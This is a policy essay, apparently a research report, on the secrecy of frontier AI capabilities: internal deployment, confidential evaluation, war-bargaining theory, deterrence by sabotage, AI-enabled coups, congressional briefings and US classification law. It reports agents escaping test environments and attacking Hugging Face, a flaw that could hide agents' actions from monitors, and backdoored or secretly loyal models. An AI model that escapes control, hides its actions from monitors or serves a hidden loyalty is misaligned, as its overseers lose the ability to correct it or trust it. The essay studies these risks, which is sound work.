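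Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to do more security work. Business Today, summarising the same report, adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use. The Hugging Face attack confirms this, since the model that did most of the damage was unreleased and being tested.

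Holding back a model keeps it away from criminals and careless customers. But it also reduces the number of outsiders who can examine the model, just when the developer's own staff are most worried about it. The public then has to rely on anonymous accounts that nobody can check. A company that keeps a model internal for safety reasons therefore needs outside reviewers more than a company that sells its model does.

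### Checking in confidence

Those reviewers can be outsiders working under confidentiality rather than the general public. In May 2026, METR published what it called the first cross-industry assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments. It had therefore identified this kind of failure and told the public about it some two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but its warning did not prevent the attack.

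A second, smaller but more direct example is a pilot of what METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, call embedded evaluation. Each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new flaws in the company's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. That two researchers found these flaws in three weeks suggests that a few independent people with good access can be as useful as many more without it.

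Publishing such flaws immediately would have been reckless. Until OpenAI fixed them, anyone could have tried to exploit them, as could an agent that had gotten onto the internet. A safety case that details a safeguard's weaknesses poses the same problem. Although Stix and colleagues worry about secret development, they recommend sharing information about internal models with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, and do not ask companies to publish all of it.

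Opening a system to everyone doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will look at it. Firefox's source code had been public for decades before Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find hundreds of flaws in it. The thousandfold increase in brainpower that Kokotajlo describes would include many people who lack the skill or time to contribute much.

Expert outsiders can be misled too. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it analysed the agents' actions with help from AI models similar to those involved. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that this analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Reviewers who work for a different organisation but rely on the same models can share a blind spot through their tools, which makes them less independent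 than they look.

The greater weakness of confidential review is that the developer usually sets the terms. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive passages. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

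The Indian Express reports that OpenAI limited METR's investigation of the attack to the week in which the agents attacked Hugging Face, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR still produced a 91-page report. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, in 38 pages. The warning signs from May, which raise the hardest questions about OpenAI's judgement, fell outside the week that OpenAI let the independent investigators examine.

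## How hidden capabilities can cause miscalculation between states

Foreign governments see even less of a developer's models than METR did, so they have to guess what the models can do. A government that guesses wrong may turn down a reasonable compromise, arm against a threat that doesn't exist, or attack. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the best-known account of how such secrets can lead to war.

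### Fearon's bargaining model

War is wasteful, so two states should be able to avoid it by dividing whatever they are disputing. Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to do so.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. The winner of a war takes it all, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A has a hidden lead that gives it an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A, and it will accept nothing less. B doesn't know about the lead and thinks the odds are even, so it values war at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and won't accept less than that. Together they demand 1.1, which is more than the prize, so no division satisfies both. If B knew about the lead, it would value war at only 0.1, and any deal that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9 would leave both better off than fighting.

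Small mistakes do no harm here. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances that each side gives itself, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war, no deal exists when

$$p_A + p_B - 1 > c_A + c_B$$

In the example, B overrates its chances by 0.3 and the war costs 0.2 in total. If B had put its chances at 35%, it would have settled for 0.25 and a deal would have been possible. The more a war would cost, the more a state can overrate its chances without ruling out a deal. This kind of miscalculation about a hidden AI capability is therefore more likely to cause a conflict that states expect to cost little, such as a campaign of cyberattacks, than an all-out nuclear war.

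A could tell B about its lead, but B would have little reason to believe it, because a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal. Evidence that convinced B might also show B how to defend itself. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. He knew how much the Japanese army had improved, and Japanese spies had found the weak points in Russia's position. Japan could not have proved any of this without revealing how it planned to win.

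A state can make its claims more believable by doing something that a weaker state would not risk, such as mobilising troops, but this can make war more likely. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues, however, that leaders have often found low-risk ways to prove their strength. In 1887, for instance, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria.

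Even if states honestly disclose their AI capabilities, they may still disagree about their chances in a war. Nobody knows how much a model that finds software flaws adds to a country's chance of winning, so American and Chinese analysts could reach very different estimates from the same test results. Fearon sets aside such disagreements because his theory covers only perfectly rational states, which would draw the same conclusions from the same information.

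### When a secret capability is worth showing

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study capabilities that work only while they are secret. A tank is still useful after the enemy learns about it, but a software flaw that lets a state disable the enemy's missiles may become worthless as soon as the enemy repairs it. They argue that a state should be more willing to reveal such a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and if the rival's response would be slow or expensive.

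*Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (Long, International Security, 2021) describes how the United States changed its mind about keeping one such capability secret. In the 1960s, it could track the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. It kept this secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and thought the Soviet Union could easily respond. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, which then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of its ability to find the submarines, and it believed the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter ones. American admirals began discussing the subject openly in Congress, partly to convince Soviet leaders that they could not afford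 to compete.

Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime. If a state reveals one during a crisis, the rival may back down, repair the weakness that the capability exploits, and return to the dispute two years later.

A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding Soviet spies false technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had seen no sign of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

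Frontier AI fits this approach fairly well. An intelligence service would want to hide a particular flaw in a rival's network, but it could reveal that it has a model able to find such flaws, because the model may find another after the rival repairs one. Anthropic did something similar when it published Mythos Preview's results but withheld the weights. The drawback is that rivals can copy the capability. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this risk for military secrets, and it is probably greater in AI, where open models are only months behind.

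A state can also mislead itself by keeping a capability secret. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a weapon may perform badly if its owners never practise with it in realistic conditions. A government with a secret AI system for cyberattacks might therefore overrate its chances in a war. This would make a deal harder to find, just as a rival's ignorance does.

### Deliberate uncertainty and arming in secret

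Two states, A and B, that start with no secrets from each other may still create some. If B were sure that A had armed heavily, B would make concessions, so A could get them without buying the weapons. But if B suspected this, it would sometimes refuse to concede, and A would then need real weapons. Each side therefore does best by keeping the other unsure whether it has armed, even though a wrong guess can lead to war.

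The danger is greater when the secret weapon would change the balance of power. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that peace prevails if states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because a state knows that if it started a threatening programme, its rival would attack before the programme was complete. A state that can hide the programme may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals can respond. Rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone.

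Suppose a rival would lose 0.6 of the prize if a secret project succeeded, and would lose 0.1 by launching a strike that reliably stops the project. The rival gains by striking if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the project exists. At a 20% chance, the strike prevents an average loss of 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 lost by striking, but four in five such strikes would hit a state that had no project. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 Iraq War, which the United States began on suspicion of weapons programmes that turned out to be inactive.

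Their model assumes that a government decides whether to arm, so a threat can deter it. An AI race differs because private companies build frontier models, mainly to sell them. A government might not stop its most successful industry when a foreign rival objects, even if the rival could see every model.

### Overestimating a rival

In the bargaining model, a state that overestimates its rival avoids war but gets a worse deal. If the true odds are even but B thinks A has an 80% chance, B will accept a share as small as 0.1. A would have settled for 0.4, and can now get up to 0.9. This gives a weak state a good reason to bluff. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong essay, repeats a story that the Soviet air force flew the same planes over a parade several times to make its fleet look larger. In a subtler case described by Holmes, Soviet warships looked more formidable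 than American ones because they carried their missiles and antennae in plain view on deck, while the American ships stored better missiles inside the hull.

Outside a single negotiation, overestimates are more dangerous. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles led the United States to build far more missiles than it needed to match him. A state that overrates a rival's secret project also has more reason to attack it.

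AI companies could easily cause similar mistakes, since they want customers and investors to think their models are strong. For instance, a foreign official who saw only Z.ai's best test score for GLM-5.3 would have overrated the model's hacking ability. Governments may also exaggerate on purpose. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken recommends that the United States consider revealing some capabilities so that competitors waste money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. If a government does this often, its rivals have less reason to believe it when it tries to reassure them.

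### When the truth invites an attack

Better information would have helped in all these cases, but accurate information can also cause a war if it shows one state that another is about to become much stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because the rising state can't commit to being generous once it is stronger.

In a simplified version of his model, A and B dispute a prize that pays 1 a year for ten years, and war costs each side 1. The two are equally strong this year, but from next year A would have a 90% chance of winning. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, it can expect only a net loss from fighting (0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1), so A can take the whole prize from then on. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets only 1. An even split for all ten years would give each side 5, better than war for both, but B has no way to make A keep to it.

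State B attacks state A in this case because it knows exactly how much stronger A will become. If A could hide its growing strength completely, B would have no reason to attack. This is probably the best argument for hiding a fast-growing lead in AI from a rival state.

Secrecy only works if it is close to complete. A rival that can see a project is under way, but not how far along it is, may attack on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro describe. Frontier AI is in roughly this position, since outsiders can see how large a data centre is but not what runs inside it. The LessWrong essay points out that a few well-placed spies could supply the missing information, so a foreign government's uncertainty depends heavily on how good its spies are.

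### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour such a race usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption for the sake of argument and point out that China would accept it too. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

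They see three ways for the United States to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely to work because so large a project would show in its energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might think it could win, but that would mean a very close race with no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the American companies faces this second danger.

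Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments should agree not to build superintelligence and should check each other's compliance. Drawing on Coe and Vaynman's research on arms control, they note that inspectors must see enough to be sure of compliance, but what they see may also help their own side in a war. This conflict is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general has both features. They expect a superintelligence project to be different because it would need unusually large data centres, which a country could keep separate from the computers that run its military AI.

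They also argue that the checks need not be perfect. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, but that holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it first. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds. An inspection system that reduced the second risk to 5% would lead the same government to hold back.

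This depends on how much each side values winning alone. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a lone racer gets 2, a lone abstainer gets 0, and each gets 1 if both race. If $q$ is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth $10q$ and racing is worth $2q + (1 - q)$, so a state should hold back whenever $q$ is above one in nine. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be at least 50% sure that the other side would hold back. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the state would race even against a rival it knew was holding back, and inspections would achieve nothing. Some officials in both countries may well see the race this way, particularly if they think the risk of losing control is small.

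The claim that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Companies sell chatbots and coding tools built on their most capable models, which can also break into computer networks. A very large data centre is now an ordinary commercial investment, so a foreign government can infer little from one about how close anyone is to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

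*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes using the same danger of attack as a deterrent. States would discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly disrupt its training runs, and could go on to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

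The proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to attack them works only if states can see each other's progress. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in the magazine AI Frontiers in 2025 that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A state that counts chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods until it was too late, or could mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it needlessly. Hiding capabilities makes both mistakes more likely. Defenders of the proposal can answer that deterrence needs only a fair chance of detection, since a government that expects to be caught half the time may still not try. This makes missed projects less of a concern, but false alarms remain a problem.

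A state that threatens sabotage also has reason to hide its capabilities. If China told the United States how it could disrupt an American training run, American engineers would remove the weakness, but if it said nothing, the United States might not believe the threat. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) models a similar situation, in which a rising state doesn't know how well its rival can slow it down by measures short of war. The rising state therefore can't tell how fast it can grow without provoking the rival, and Schram finds that outcomes can get worse when the rival becomes better at sabotage. A threat to bomb a data centre avoids this problem because the buildings are hard to hide or protect, but it is also the threat most likely to start a war.

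### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much less. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" and the Chinese text kept "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or commits a government to describe its most capable models.

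In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel. Trump and Xi met again later that month in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports Bessent's claim that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes mutual inspections unlikely for now.

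An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it does little about hidden strength. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. An early warning would help, but they might not believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Logs of what the agents did would be more convincing than a warning alone.

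The warning also can't arrive before the developer knows what has happened. If Hugging Face or the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report until OpenAI noticed what its agents had done.

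## Secret capabilities and the concentration of power

If a government learns what an AI system can do only when the developer chooses to say so, it has little control over that developer. Today this mostly means that officials hear about accidents late. If the system were much more capable, the few people who control it could gain power over everyone else before outsiders knew there was anything to resist.

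### How a secret becomes power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research nonprofit Forethought, describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a very small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. One danger they identify is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to an AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These people could set many copies of it to work on their plans, while their opponents relied on weaker models and human advisers.

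Stix and colleagues describe how this might begin inside a company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model, perhaps because the company is worried about leaks. They may start with legitimate work and drift into using the model for their own ends. Ordinary corporate abuse usually needs many people and leaves a paper trail, but here the model would do most of the work those people would otherwise do.

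The number of people a plot needs matters because any of them can refuse to take part or report it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Suppose each person in a plot has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.2% if the plot needs 300 people and 82% if it needs ten. The leaders would presumably pick the ten for their loyalty, which would further improve the plot's chances.

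Outsiders also can't oppose what they don't know about. Stix and colleagues point out that a company might progress very fast through better software alone, with no warning sign visible to outsiders. Competitors would not build defences against a hacking tool they had never heard of, and legislators would not know what to ask. Courts need someone to bring a case, which is hard to do when the evidence is secret. In February 2013, the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, or was certain to.

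A company could become this powerful without planning to. Stix and colleagues suggest that a government might come to depend on one company's AI for its most important operations, and then find it too risky to confront the company.

The value of exclusive access to an AI system depends on how far ahead the system is. A lead as small as that of Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would not be enough to take over a country. The danger becomes serious if automated AI research turns a small lead into a large one while secrecy keeps rivals and regulators from noticing.

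### Hidden loyalties

A model can also serve a small group while millions of people use it. Davidson and colleagues worry that the head of an AI project could train models to be secretly loyal to him. Military robots with such loyalties might pass every security test and later take part in a coup. If a secretly loyal model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Experiments suggest this is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams looked for a goal that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could study the weights and training data found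 it, but the team that could only send the model questions did not.

Ordinary users sometimes notice cruder biases. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 saw the model searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI, which Musk owns, treated this as a fault and changed the model's instructions. Users could see this behavior only because the company had released the model and showed them its searches.

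Disclosing a model's capabilities would do little to expose a hidden loyalty, because tests of skill don't measure whose interests a model is trained to serve. To detect one, an outsider would need to examine how the developer trained the model.

### Who holds the secret, and who could act

Company leaders who keep a capability secret have the system and plenty of money, but no police or army. They can still control when everyone else finds out about a problem. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, without telling the public, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website. A company would have much stronger reasons to hide a decisive capability than an embarrassing incident like this one.

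Unlike a company's leaders, a head of government commands armed forces and can make information legally secret, but he depends on private developers for AI unless the state builds its own system. Davidson and colleagues fear that he could use AI systems that obey only him to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. If he and the company's leaders share the secret, they can supply the AI while he supplies military force and legal secrecy.

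In the American system, these audiences could do roughly the following if someone told them:

| Who is told | If company leaders hold the secret | If a head of government holds it | If they hold it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies | can investigate, prosecute or cancel contracts | officials can refuse orders, but may lose their jobs | officials can investigate, but their leader may protect the company |
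| Legislators | can question executives and pass laws | can cut funding, hold hearings or impeach | can do all of these, but both sources are unwilling |
| Courts | can hear cases from people the company has harmed | can rule a programme unlawful, unless the government pleads state secrecy | may face that plea even when someone sues the company |
| Competitors | can build defences and offer customers an alternative | can refuse government work | may face a rival with state protection |
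| Voters | can press politicians to act | can vote the leader out | can vote out the leader, but not the executives |

### Telling only the executive

If company leaders hold the secret, the executive branch is the obvious place to report it, because it has investigators and can act quickly. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* gives a small example of a quick response. During tests, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of President Trump's AI task force, said the government immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

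But a president who learns that a company has an exceptional system for hacking or persuasion may prefer to use it. Congress, the courts and the public would know no more than before, and the people with the secret would now include the commander of the military. In the AI Futures Project's essay, Kokotajlo expects that executives who wanted to abuse their power would tell the president early, so that he would regard any later whistleblower as a traitor.

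American oversight of AI in 2026 relied heavily on the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton's task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. The White House's framework for testing new models is confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that nobody has to publish the results. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" while officials worked with companies on secret safety measures. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

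None of this shows that anyone planned to misuse an AI system, and there are good reasons to hide the details of a safeguard from attackers. But if a president wanted to misuse such a system, he could dismiss most of the officials best placed to know about it.

### Briefing a few members of Congress

A compromise would be to tell a handful of legislators as well. Congress has long experience of this with covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees of both chambers before a covert action begins. Since 1980, the president has been allowed to inform only the "Gang of Eight" in extraordinary circumstances: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

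The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the idea of notifying only a few members of Congress to a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter did not tell the congressional intelligence committees about the attempt until it was over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could at least tell a smaller group, so that someone responsible for oversight would know.

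The eight can object to a covert action but cannot veto it. They have some influence over funding, because the CIA usually pays for new operations from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. But to persuade the committees not to refill it, the eight would first have to tell the committees about the operation. Supporters of the arrangement say it protects the most sensitive operations and lets the eight take their concerns directly to the president.

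Critics reply that the members can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. They also say that presidents use the procedure too often, reveal too little, and sometimes give members no chance to approve or disapprove. The president can withhold advance notice even from the eight, if he informs the full committees in a "timely fashion" afterwards and gives his reasons.

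An even smaller group, the Gang of Four, consists of the senior members of the two intelligence committees. No statute requires or defines Gang of Four briefings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* notes that the Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance programme only to these four. The Federation also reported that Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the programme was not a covert action, so the rules for restricted notice should not have applied to it.

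After a briefing on that programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate it without consulting staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy of the letter because he could do little else. A senator briefed on a frontier model under the same rules would have much the same problem, since few politicians have the technical expertise to judge a safety case.

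Congress tried to fix some of this in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee wanted the committees, not the president, to decide when to restrict a briefing. After the administration said the president's advisers would recommend a veto, Congress passed milder changes. The president now has to give written reasons for restricting a briefing, and after 180 days he must either open the information to all members of the intelligence committees or explain why he can't. That delay is too long for AI, because open models could catch up with a frontier model's general abilities in the meantime.

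Developers have begun to give similar briefings about AI. Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026) reports that both companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions in April. Including staff is an improvement on the Gang of Eight briefings. In July, Sam Altman planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on OpenAI's coming models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* that Altman was also due to meet Senator Mark Warner, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public.

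Neither company appears to have been legally required to hold these meetings, whereas the covert action rules, though weak, require a president to tell someone. In September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, which suggests that the selective meetings had not satisfied him.

### Objections

A company that announces a model still has sole use of it. Publicity doesn't remove anyone's power, but it can let other people use powers they already have. In June 2013, newspapers published a secret court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records to the American government. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show in court that the programme collected its records. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme,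 and Congress voted to end it the next month.

Those two years could be far too long in AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose other safeguards besides disclosure. Developers would enforce rules against using AI for a coup, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

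Congress has begun to consider three bills that would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal deployment. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also give the power to block a model to the commerce secretary, who serves the president, so Congress would still need a way to check how the secretary used it.

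Sharing the use of a system, as Davidson and colleagues propose, does not add developers to the race to build a better one. A Senate committee, for example, could put questions to a company's best model without building its own. This distinction matters because critics of openness can also argue that several well-informed competitors are more dangerous than one. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but that result is about the number of developers.

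Giving more people access to a capability can still increase the danger, depending on the capability. A coup requires an advantage over one's opponents, so it becomes harder if they have the same tools. Spreading an engineered virus requires no such advantage, and each extra person who can do it adds to the risk. The argument for sharing is therefore strong for strategy, legal analysis and cyber defence, and weak for biology. Bostrom's trade-off between monopoly and a dangerously close race also remains if openness brings in more developers.

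Another objection is that a state project could be secret and still properly supervised. Such a project has some advantages over a company, since Congress controls its budget and the Constitution limits its officials in ways that don't apply to company executives. But the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In February 1944, the secretary of war and two colleagues told three leaders of the House about the bomb because they needed money for it, and the three agreed to get the funding approved without explaining its purpose to other members. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state project to build superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy, because whoever controlled the system might escape the usual checks on the government.

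A secret project could in principle be supervised well, but that would take much more than briefing eight people. The supervisors would need to include members of the opposition, employ technical staff with security clearances, hear about a capability before officials use it, and be able to cut off the project's funding. They would also need their own experts to check the system for hidden loyalties, since its builders could have added one without the officials in charge knowing.

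## Classifying frontier AI research under national security law

Private companies do nearly all frontier AI research, and the US government can't make their work secret just by declaring it dangerous. But four existing powers let the government restrict some of what these companies know or build.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Longest prison term | What it reaches at a private AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
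| Executive Order 13526 | disclosure could damage national security, and the government owns, produced or controls the information | the president, or officials with classification authority | 10 years, under the Espionage Act | work done for the government |
| Atomic Energy Act | the information concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | the law itself; for private information, the energy secretary or deputy secretary must confirm it | life | answers, and perhaps weights, that reveal nuclear secrets |
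| Invention Secrecy Act | a patent application that would harm national security if published | a defence agency, through the patent office | 2 years | methods the company tries to patent |
| Export controls | transfer of a controlled item abroad or to a foreign person | the Commerce Department | 20 years | weights and unpublished technology; whether they reach the use of a model is disputed |

### Ordinary classification

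Officials classify most government secrets under *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official must be able to describe how disclosure could damage national security, and the information must fall into a listed category. Frontier AI would fit at least one category, which covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But the government must also own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it, so the order does not cover a training method that a company develops with its own money.

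Different rules apply when a company works for the government. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a contractor or grant-holder produces information that seems to need classifying, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The agency could classify a version of a model that a company had adapted for a secret military task, but the company would still own the underlying commercial model.

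Officials can also classify information that government testers produce. If CAISI found that a model could shut down a power grid, the government could classify CAISI's report, but the developer could still publish the same finding from its own tests.

AI developers' staff lose some freedom to disclose information if they accept access to government secrets. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking skills (Executive Order 14409; Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Company staff who want to see such a test need security clearances and must promise to keep its contents secret. Courts enforce these promises strictly. In 1980, the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, although the government did not claim that the book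 contained classified information. A government that wanted more secrecy from AI companies would therefore meet less legal resistance by making secrecy a condition of contracts than by imposing it without their agreement.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify it, as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The information is "born classified", even if a private scientist discovers it without government help. She may legally make the discovery and then lose the right to keep her own notes because she has no clearance.

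Since 1998, classifying privately produced information as Restricted Data has required a personal, written decision by the energy secretary or the deputy secretary. The first decision under this rule, in June 2001, covered parts of SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers.

The government had intervened in private research before. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked four companies to stop research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four complied. In 1972, the Commission also told anyone working on ways to separate isotopes to notify it as soon as they had demonstrated one, so that it could tell them what to keep secret. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, first described SILEX as a unique case but published a correction after a current and a former head of classification at the Department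 of Energy recalled two others: another laser enrichment process, and some of the laser fusion technology that KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the data would be used for either purpose can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

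A method for training AI is not nuclear weapons data, however capable the resulting model is. But Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model's answer could be Restricted Data if it explained how to build a nuclear bomb, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources. The developer of a closed model can filter such answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. An open model's weights might also be Restricted Data, because its developer can't reliably stop people from extracting the information.

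Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a developer's own warnings about nuclear risks could help show that it had reason to expect harm. They don't cite a case in which a court has applied the act to an AI model. If they are right, though, the act gives developers a reason to say less about their models' most dangerous abilities.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. Several thousand are in force. Inventors can claim compensation. An inventor who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

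In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew it within a couple of months, after the university and the press objected.

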